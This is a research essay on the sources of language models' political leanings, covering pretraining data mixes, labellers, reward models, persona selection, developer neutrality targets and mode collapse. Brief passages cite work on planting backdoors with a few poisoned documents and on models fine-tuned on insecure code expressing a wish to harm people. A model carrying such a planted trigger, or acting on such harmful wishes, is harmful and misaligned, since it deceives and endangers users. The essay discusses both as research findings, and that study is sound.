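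The results show that text can influence a model without being recent, since the added passages were mixed into the ordinary text. The studies that used continued pretraining cannot separate the effect of recency from that of content. Waight and colleagues reached their figure of almost 80 percent at the first of ten checkpoints. Because the figure cannot exceed 100 percent, ten times as many articles could have raised it by little more than 20 points, however much the model changed. Their measure also counts how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so it is unsuitable for testing whether the effect is proportional to the amount of added text.

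The effect of added documents seems to depend on how much of the relevant text they make up, which the formula can accommodate. Graf and colleagues cite work by Souly and others in which a small and nearly constant number of documents could plant a "backdoor", a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase, however large the corpus was. An unusual trigger appears almost nowhere else, so those few documents are nearly all of the relevant text. A corpus contains a great deal of text on both sides of abortion or taxation, so a few hundred documents should hardly change the balance. The backdoor results therefore don't show that political opinions are equally easy to plant.

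A proper test of proportionality would train models from scratch on corpora in which, say, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the passages on a policy support it, with many authors on each side and the passages shuffled. Proportionality predicts that the models' support for the policy would rise in step with these percentages. Jiang and colleagues came close to this design by training models from scratch on Democratic tweets only, Republican tweets only, or equal numbers of both. But they reported only which party favoured each name, and gave the mixed model different prompts from the other two, so their results can't show whether its opinions fell halfway between those of the other models. Graf and colleagues controlled the shares more finely, but they studied a preference between companies, which few people hold as part of a wider political outlook.

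Even if a base model's opinions shift in proportion to its training mix, the shift might not reach people who use the fine-tuned version. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary dialogues without the added passages, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift produced by the largest share of those passages, and the two largest models kept less than 15 percent. The change in Llama 2 was still clear after fine-tuning, but the model was fine-tuned in English and questioned in Chinese.

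## Where the shift after fine-tuning comes from

Fine-tuned models tend to give more left-leaning answers than their base models, for at least four possible reasons. The people who rate the answers may pass on their own politics. The qualities that developers ask them to reward, such as truthfulness, may correlate with left-leaning statements. Fine-tuning may make the model write like one kind of author in the training text, who happens to hold left-leaning views. Or developers may deliberately train the model toward a political position they have chosen. More than one of these could affect the same model.

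### The people who judge the answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It also reports an anonymous survey answered by 19 of the contractors who served as judges, whom OpenAI calls labellers. The table compares the results with the groups of Americans that OpenAI's fine-tuned models matched best in OpinionQA.

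| Trait | OpenAI's labellers | Americans whom the models matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 89% had a degree | Well educated |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over | Hardly any difference by age in text-davinci-003 |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All American, by design |
| Income | Not asked | High |
| Religion | Not asked | None, or one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism |
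| Politics | Not asked | Liberal |

Santurkar and colleagues say that the two sets of people match, but education is the only clear overlap. About three of the 19 labellers were American. Most people in the Philippines and Bangladesh are religious, so contractors from those countries aren't an obvious source of the views of rich, secular Americans. Santurkar and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the match does not show that their method reveals the make-up of OpenAI's workforce, because the company hasn't disclosed which data or workers it used for its commercial models.

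The labellers had limited freedom to reward their own politics. OpenAI chose people who tended to agree with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, using a rough cut-off of 75 percent agreement, so their ratings partly reflected the researchers' judgment. Also, only 7.7 percent of the prompts used to train the scoring model asked for opinionated content of any kind, and 1.1 percent asked for a moral judgment.

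If labellers' politics decided a model's politics, models with different labellers should lean different ways. Workforces do differ. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports labellers who were more likely to be White and American. Yet the three open models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with their base versions come from companies in China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and all three moved left. (This isn't decisive, since developers often train on answers written by other companies' models, and so may borrow the judgments of other companies' labellers.)

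Labellers' values might also pass into a model indirectly, through their judgments on non-political subjects. In a small informal test of this, experimenters trained four copies of a Qwen model by DPO, each on about 600 preferences from people in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), and left out all conversations about values or controversies. None of the copies matched its own country's answers in GlobalOpinionQA reliably better than it matched the other countries'.

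That result is weak evidence. The model had only half a billion parameters, and the experimenters read its opinions from the probabilities of the answer options. Models of that size answer such questions almost regardless of their content, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The result also can't show what happens when labellers judge answers about abortion or taxes.

### The qualities that training rewards

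Preference training can push a model's opinion either way. In *ZYN* (2023), researchers had a small language model, GPT-Neo, answer questions about guns from OpinionQA. A second language model scored the replies by answering "Is the AI against guns?" Before this training, GPT-Neo had no clear position, and the estimated probability that it was against guns centred on 0.5. The average rose to 0.72 after training that rewarded opposition to guns, and fell to 0.14 after training that rewarded the reverse.

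Ordinary preference training doesn't reward a position on guns so directly, but it often leaves models leaning left. Santurkar and colleagues cite Perez and others (2022), who found that models trained on human feedback tended to take left-leaning positions, for example on gun rights. The lean doesn't extend to every subject, and it doesn't seem to grow steadily with more training. Varying the amount of RLHF made little difference to whose opinions Anthropic's 2023 model resembled.

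Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for the source of the lean in the scoring models that guide RLHF. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in as similar a style as possible. Three published scoring models, all trained on people's general preferences between answers, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. (Fulay and colleagues also cite the work by Perez and others, as evidence that language models take right-leaning positions on some topics.)

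People prefer answers for many reasons, so the researchers then tested the effect of truthfulness alone. They built new scoring models from three sizes of Pythia base model, training them only to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four sources: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and source, the scoring model favoured the left-leaning political statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

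Nobody has settled what causes the shift. Fulay and colleagues tested the most obvious explanation, political material among the supposedly neutral facts used for training. They found it in only about 2 percent of the common-falsehood questions and less than 1 percent of the other sources, and the lean remained when they removed what they had found and then trained the models.

The lean could also be an artefact of style. If a word such as "not" is more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a scoring model might learn to give lower scores to statements that contain it. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that sees only short runs of words. On the facts written by language models, it showed a similar lean, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three sources, its lean was not clearly related to that of the larger models. The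 test doesn't rule out subtler artefacts, including any that GPT-3.5 introduced when it wrote the political statements.

The remaining possibility, which people argue about most, is that left-leaning statements score higher because more of them agree with established facts. The results by topic offer a rough check. Each figure below combines the general lean with the adjustment for that topic in the researchers' regression. A negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

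| Topic | Scoring models trained on general preferences | Scoring models trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

In the right-hand column, for models trained on truth, the left lean is over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and the lean on the death penalty is to the right. This is evidence against the idea that training on truth favours the left because the left has the facts on its side. If that were the reason, climate change should stand out, since that dispute depends on scientific findings more than most do, while much of the disagreement about unions is about values. Climate change does stand out in the left-hand column, so factual content may explain more of the lean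 in scoring models trained on general preferences.

The lean might also come from the starting model. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of any pretraining corpus that Ceron and colleagues measured. A base model trained on it may already associate accurate, textbook-like prose with left-leaning positions, and training it to score true statements highly would bring out that association. Researchers could check this by swapping the labels so that false statements earn the high scores. The lean should then reverse if it depends on truth, but stay if any training of this kind brings it out.

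These results are for scoring models. Fulay and colleagues did not use those models to train a language model, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

### An author who was already in the corpus

The selection view generalizes the idea that training on one quality brings out others associated with it. On this view, fine-tuning makes a model write by default like one of the many kinds of author in the corpus. The model then expresses that kind of author's opinions, though fine-tuning has taught it few new ones.

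On this view, fine-tuning changes the weights of the author types in the mixture formula but not the answers each type gives. Suppose careful professionals write 10 percent of the text that resembles a certain prompt, and 80 percent of them support some policy, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. A base model would support the policy 48.5 percent of the time. If fine-tuning on polite, well-organised answers about cooking and spreadsheets raised the professionals' weight to 90 percent, support would rise to 76.5 percent, even though none of those answers were about the policy.

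OpenAI's instructions to its labellers are consistent with this explanation. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The labelling form also had a box for marking answers inappropriate for such an assistant. Labellers who follow these instructions reward a professional manner whatever their own politics. This could explain how contractors in Manila and Dhaka might produce a model that sounds like an American graduate.

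*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the view, which it traces to Andreas and others. It describes a base model as something like an author who can write many characters, and fine-tuning as selecting and refining one of them, "the Assistant". On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the request that way. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

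Their best evidence is that training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on other subjects. For example, models trained to write insecure computer code have expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the request in each example openly asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader change mostly disappears. Similarly, a model trained to give birds their nineteenth-century names began to answer as if it lived in that century, and said there were 38 US states.

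Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from patterns inside the models that represent traits such as sarcasm or secrecy in ordinary text. These patterns remain after fine-tuning, and artificially strengthening them makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

None of this evidence is about poll questions, and it applies to the leftward shift only if the author whom fine-tuning selects leans left. Nobody seems to have measured the politics of text written in an assistant-like manner. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered collection used late in OLMo 3's pretraining, leaned slightly less to the left than Dolma 3, which is a slight hint against a left-leaning author. But heavy filtering doesn't specifically select text written in an assistant's manner.

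*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) did use political questions, and its result was puzzling. Terry trained two copies of a fine-tuned Qwen model on about a hundred examples each, in which the user asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, because each would generalise from its region's political associations. The selection view would suggest the same outcome if the training picked out a typical fan from each region.

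Both copies changed their political answers in much the same way. When asked to rate support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, the original model almost always answered 9, while both copies sometimes answered 1. Both also became more favourable to gun rights and abortion, so neither moved clearly to the left or right.

Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the copies to state opinions, which the original model usually says it doesn't have, or damaged their ability to answer coherently. When he asked for reasons, some copies produced nonsense ("Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection"), and the southern copy sometimes said that its rating of 1 for gay marriage should have been a 9. The design may also have made the training unlikely to select a coherent author, because a person has one favourite team or a few, and a model trained to name 99 different favourites doesn't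 resemble any real fan. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that any regional hint will make a model adopt that region's politics, but not against the idea that fine-tuning selects a coherent author.

### How to tell selection from new teaching

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the selected author's opinions in the corpus and keeping the fine-tuning the same. In the example above, they would alter the professionals' text so that 20 percent of them support the policy instead of 80, then train a new base model. Its support would fall only from 48.5 to 42.5 percent, because professionals write little of the text. If fine-tuning selects an author, support after the same fine-tuning would be 22.5 percent instead of 76.5. If fine-tuning teaches the opinion directly, the two fine-tuned models would give much the same answer.

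A simpler test needs no retraining. Marks and colleagues mention that developers once turned base models into rough assistants using only a prompt that began with fourteen example conversations in which an assistant is helpful. Researchers could give a base model a similar prompt with no political content, then ask it poll questions. If selection is the main cause, the answers should move most of the way towards those of the fine-tuned version. If the answers don't change, fine-tuning has probably added something that the prompt can't bring out, though fourteen conversations may also be too few to pick out the right author.

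Removing every political example from the fine-tuning data would also help. Fulay and colleagues came close to this with their scoring models, and the models still had a political lean. But that alone can't confirm selection, since a hidden artefact in the remaining data would produce the same result.

The two explanations also overlap. Training can first select an existing author and then, with enough further examples, give that author a combination of opinions that nobody in the corpus holds. The version of the essay *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong lists as an open question whether models will remain as persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. A reader there called the question especially important because reinforcement learning could come to use more computing power than pretraining.

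### Targets that developers set

Developers have a commercial reason to care whether their models lean politically. Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. The researchers also found that a prompt could make many models' answers more neutral, and that more users trusted the neutral answers.

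OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The company tests for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

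The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Emotional liberal questions biased the answers more than emotional conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* also mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

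Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports that since early 2024 the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic also asks for this behaviour in the instructions it places before each conversation on its website.

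Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic ran its own models with the website's instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the conditions weren't equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, though GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time.

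Both tests measure how a model treats users. A model could help equally with essays for and against a wealth tax and still support the tax every time it is polled.

Phan, Kim and colleagues made this sort of balance a direct aim of training in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They argue that a model can favour a side without stating a view, for example by adding more caveats to criticism of socialism than to criticism of capitalism. On matched requests, they measure *sentiment consistency*, which is high if the model treats both subjects in the same tone, and *helpfulness consistency*, which is high if it gives both requests a substantial answer. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can do well on the first by hedging everything and on the second by agreeing to every request.

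Their training method uses reinforcement learning, with about 500 prompts for each aim. For tone, another model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini then places each of the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and the reward is highest at 3. The researchers multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that avoids the question gets a low reward. The table shows the effect on Qwen3 14B, a fine-tuned model, and results for three commercial models. The results in the last column come from Anthropic's set of paired requests.

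| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model has an advantage in the first two columns because its training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measures. The last column is fairer because its requests differ considerably from the training prompts. The method also relies on Gemini to define balance. If Gemini's left-leaning answers are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them will be off centre, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They checked several models for this imbalance before choosing one, but had no human-written answers for comparison.

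They also asked the trained model to choose between American policy proposals. They write that its preferences became more centrist, but in the caption for the same result they write that it stayed within the original model's range, so the change was probably small. Training can therefore make a model's behavior much more balanced without changing its underlying preferences much.

Targets like these make a deployed model's answers weak evidence about its corpus. Suppose one base model supports a policy 30 percent of the time and another 70 percent, because their corpora differ by that much. If developers train both to set out the arguments on each side and decline to choose, the two will give users nearly the same answer, and nobody could infer either corpus from it. Any lean that remains is no easier to trace, since it could come from the corpus, the labellers, the scoring model, the selected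 author or a skewed idea of balance. The instructions that a company places before each conversation can change it again. Tracing the lean requires asking the same questions at every stage of training, which outsiders can do only with models such as OLMo 3, whose developers have released the intermediate versions.

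## Why fine-tuned models give one answer where people disagree

Fine-tuning can change which answer a model gives most often, and it can make the model's answers less varied. Suppose a base model supports a policy 55 percent of the time, the same share as the public. If the fine-tuned version supports it 45 percent of the time, the most common answer changes, but the answers are as varied as before. If it supports the policy 98.5 percent of the time, the most common answer stays the same, but the variety is almost gone. The OpinionQA score, which measures how closely the model matches the public, falls from 1 to 0.90 in the first case and to 0.565 in the second, so a loss of variety can lower the score far more than a change in the most common answer.

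OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues took several political groups' answers on contentious topics, sharpened them until each group's most common answer dominated, and compared models with both the real and the sharpened answers. Text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates, but not to the real range of answers within either group. For example, it put 99 percent of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats.

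Researchers call this loss of spread *mode collapse*, after the statistical term for the most common answer.

### How a small preference becomes near-unanimity

Preference training usually rewards answers that score well and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, r(y) the answer's reward and b the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

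Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − b ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer, which gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)

When there are two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first by exp(gap/b), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the base model gives the first answer 55 percent of the time and the second 45 percent, so the odds of the first are 1.22. If the gap is 4b, training multiplies those odds by 54.6, raising them to 66.7, and the model then gives the first answer 98.5 percent of the time.

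The penalty does little to prevent this. A model that dropped the 45 percent answer altogether would incur a penalty of only 0.60b, whereas in next-word training, ruling out an answer found in the text makes the loss infinite. *SimBench* attributes the narrowing of fine-tuned models to this difference in training.

A mild preference among the judges can produce a gap of 4b. Developers commonly fit the scoring model so that the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first answer. If 60 percent of judges prefer it, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is about 4b when b is 0.1. The table shows the result for a base model that gives the first answer 55 percent of the time.

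| Judges who prefer the first answer | First answer after training, b = 1 | First answer after training, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 98.6% |
| 52% | 57% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 48% | 53% | 35% |
| 40% | 45% | 2% |

Judges who disagree with each other can thus produce a model that almost always gives the same answer. The last row also shows that a model's most common answer can change at the same time as its answers become less varied.

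When the judges are evenly divided, this process keeps the base model's proportions, so it doesn't amplify a tilt in the corpus unless the reward depends on that tilt, which it may well do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and others in which annotators favoured answers that base models find more probable, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If this preference adds a ln p₀(y) to the reward, where a is its strength, the optimum becomes proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + a/b. At a power of 5, a 70–30 split in the base model becomes 98.6 to 1.4, while a 55–45 split becomes only 73 to 27. This preference can therefore turn a clear majority into near-unanimity, but a slight majority needs some additional influence to get there.

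Repeated training can supply that push. Developers often use a trained model to generate answers for the next round of preference training, and may also measure the next penalty from that model. Each round then multiplies the odds again, so four rounds with a gap of b have the same effect as one round with a gap of 4b. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that such repeated training with a related method can remain stable, swing back and forth indefinitely or lose nearly all its spread, depending on the settings. They say their insights extend to DPO.

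### Narrowing without a political preference

The same loss of spread appears on questions that involve no opinion. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78 percent of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Neither the politics of the judges nor the balance of views in the corpus can explain this clustering on particular numbers.

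They also asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with a probability of 30 percent, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. Raising the temperature setting could not fix this, because on some tasks the model favored one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

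Jang and colleagues tested when the spread of answers disappears by giving similar tasks to OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the open OLMo models, at each stage of its training. The figures are the number of answers in every 100 that would have to change to match the requested proportions.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Error per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32 |
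| After preference fine-tuning (DPO) | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 44 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in error, although it uses no reward. The error also rose from 20 to 45 in a Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning. The reward formula therefore explains at most part of the narrowing. Further training alone isn't the cause. A Qwen base model that received trillions of extra tokens, mostly without instructions, had a slightly lower error than the original (17 against 20), while the fine-tuned version had an error of 54.

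Supervised fine-tuning might narrow opinions by making the model write like one type of author, which removes the disagreement between types. But that would not explain why the model also picks from a narrower range of random numbers, so there must also be a more general cause.

### Where people agree and where they don't

If fine-tuning concentrates a model's answers, it should help on questions where people largely agree and hurt where they are divided. *SimBench* found this pattern. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. Its main part has 7,167 questions, each with a description of the people who answered it. It tested 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters where the size is public.

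The accuracy measure is based on the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the human answers. An even spread over the options scores 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 100. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

The researchers then compared 13 base models with their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as the entropy of the human answers rose, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). Fine-tuning lowered the score only when entropy was above about 0.8, which on a two-option question means a split closer than about 76 to 24.

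A statistical breakdown attributes a loss of 1.7 points to the reduced entropy and a gain of 6.5 points to fine-tuning's other effects, which probably include better instruction-following. This split depends on the causal model's assumptions, but it explains how fine-tuned models can narrow their answers too much and still do better overall.

The comparison also measures the two types of model differently. The researchers read base models' probabilities for the answer letters, but asked fine-tuned models to state percentages because their letter probabilities gave much worse results, often worse than an even spread. *SimBench* therefore shows that fine-tuned models' estimates are too narrow on divided questions. It is weaker evidence about the models' own answers, which are probably narrower still.

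### Whether base models only benefit from even answers

Evenly spread answers match divided groups best in *SimBench*, as in OpinionQA. SimBench's score doesn't remove this effect, because it divides the error on each question by the average for the whole dataset. An even spread therefore scores 100 on a perfectly divided question and below zero on one where nearly everyone agrees.

The average errors on the main questions give a first check:

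| Model | Base, error per 100 answers | Fine-tuned, error per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.8 | 22.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.1 | 27.7 |
| Even spread | 33.5 | 33.5 |

The first two base models have errors about a fifth smaller than an even spread would have, so their answers contain some information. The Llama base model is barely better than an even spread, despite its size.

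To see what happens on divided questions, one can use the researchers' regression, which predicts a model's error from the dataset, the model and the entropy of the human answers. For OLMo 2 32B on OpinionQA questions, it implies roughly these errors:

| Human split on a two-option question | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 27 | 18 | 40 |
| 76–24 | 19 | 22 | 26 |
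| 50–50 | 14 | 24 | 0 |

These are rough estimates, because the regression fits straight lines and assumes that entropy affects all base models equally. At a 76–24 split, the base model beats both its fine-tuned version and the even spread, so its advantage doesn't come from evenness alone. At 50–50, it still beats the fine-tuned version, but the even spread, which requires no information about opinion, would do better than either. Base models' advantage on the most divided questions is therefore weak evidence that they have learned how opinion is distributed.

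Jang and colleagues found similar results on tasks with known proportions. On the three tasks with uneven targets, spreading answers evenly would give an average error of 30 in every 100. The three base models averaged between 24 and 26, only slightly better. On the 70–30 task, their errors of 3 to 15 were clearly better than the 20 from an even spread, but none of them beat an even spread on a task with one popular answer out of five.

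### Pluralism between answers and within one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three kinds of pluralism that people might want from a model. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population does. An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers in one reply. A *steerably pluralistic* model takes on a particular perspective when asked.

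The diffuse-prior account predicts that a base model's answers will vary in the same proportions as the views of the people who wrote the relevant text. The *Roadmap* suggests that fine-tuning reduces this kind of pluralism.

The paper measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' and people's answers to GlobalOpinionQA. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The distance between Americans and Japanese is 0.26, so even the base models differed from Americans more than the Japanese did.

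OpenAI's GPT-3 models were an exception. Fine-tuning hardly changed the distance from Americans' answers (0.40 to 0.42), and on a personality questionnaire the fine-tuned model was closer to people than the base model was (0.44 against 0.60). The researchers advise caution because they couldn't confirm that the fine-tuned model was built from that base model. Later work also suggests that models' answers don't always narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's outputs can be more varied than people's.

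A model can lose distributional pluralism and gain Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports this in Llama 2, which set out both sides after fine-tuning. Some developers may prefer such replies, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to give them. But readers can't tell from a hundred such replies whether the corpus favoured one side by 55 to 45 or by 90 to 10.

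### Restoring the spread

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) restored much of the spread of answers by changing the fine-tuning data. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting people's survey responses or drawing random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers in random order. The model trains on the answers by ordinary next-word prediction. Since it can't predict which answer will come first, it achieves the lowest loss by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs.

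The method was tested on datasets kept out of training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) from human answers on GlobalOpinionQA.

| Model | Base | Usual fine-tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The Spectrum Tuning comparison is fairer than the one in *SimBench* because it uses the same method to read every model's answer probabilities. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 cases, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The resulting models do worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones on standard tests of ability.

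The method also worked on models that had already received the usual fine-tuning. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as with base models. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to erase a model's information about how answers vary, or at least the loss is easy to reverse.

Training on survey answers doesn't always have this effect. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on interviews and more than 400,000 survey records. The trained Qwen model predicted individuals' attitudes with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 45 percent for the untrained model with a few examples in its prompt. But its error in predicting the distribution for whole groups barely changed, going from 0.372 to 0.385, and the other two models also showed almost no change.

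Other methods change the reward or the choice of examples. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions one that keeps rare but good answers in the preference data and another that gives unusual answers more weight. These should increase variety, but more variety doesn't guarantee correct proportions. If the right split is 80–20, a model that moves from 99–1 to 50–50 is more varied but still wrong. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes this point and proposes training models to draw answers in the proportions they state.

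Prompts can help without any training. In Zhang and others' *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks for several answers together with their probabilities. Jang and colleagues asked for percentages, which works in much the same way. For studies that need a separate answer from each simulated person, they varied the wording and the order of the options between calls, which cut the error by 21 percent. Some of that gain may come only from flattening the distribution of answers, since changing the order also spreads out the answers of a model with no view.

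Most of these methods train a model to match the answers of a human population or proportions that someone has specified. If the model then matches a poll, it has learned to do so from this training, so its answers are no longer evidence about its original corpus.

### Testing direction and proportion separately

If a fine-tuned model supports a policy 98.5 percent of the time, we can infer little about its corpus from that figure. By the reward formula, the base model could have supported the policy 90 percent of the time with a reward gap of 2b, 55 percent with a gap of 4b, or 20 percent with a gap of 5.6b. Fine-tuning changes the proportion in all three cases, and in the last it also turns the base model's minority answer into the majority answer.

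However, fine-tuned models may often keep the direction. One Spectrum Tuning test gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next one. The table converts the average loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's real answer.

| Model | Correct, base | Correct, fine-tuned | Typical probability, base | Typical probability, fine-tuned |
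|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The fine-tuned models' first choices were nearly as accurate as the base models', but two of the three fine-tuned models gave far too little probability to the other answers. The models were making predictions about other people, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own opinions.

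For the diffuse-prior account, comparing direction and comparing proportions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 52, 60 and 75 percent of the relevant text supports three policies. A fine-tuned model that supports each of them 99 percent of the time matches the majority side on all three, but misses the proportions by an average of 37 points. A base model that supports them 45, 62 and 73 percent of the time gets the majority side wrong on the first policy, but misses the proportions by an average of less than 4 points. The base model mirrors its corpus much better, even though the fine-tuned model matches the majority side more often.

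A test of direction should therefore focus on questions where the corpus leans clearly one way. At 55–45, a reward gap of just over 0.2b can change the leading answer, so a mismatch there means little. A test of proportion should use the average gap.

Where the base model is available, researchers can also distinguish sharpening from a lean in the reward by plotting the fine-tuned model's log odds on each question against the base model's. If training only adds a reward unrelated to the base model's answers, the points should follow a line with a slope of 1, shifted up or down by any general lean. If training favours answers that were already common, the slope should be steeper. The test needs many samples or direct access to the probabilities, because a model that supports a policy 98.5 percent of the time will give the same answer in all of 100 samples about one time in five.
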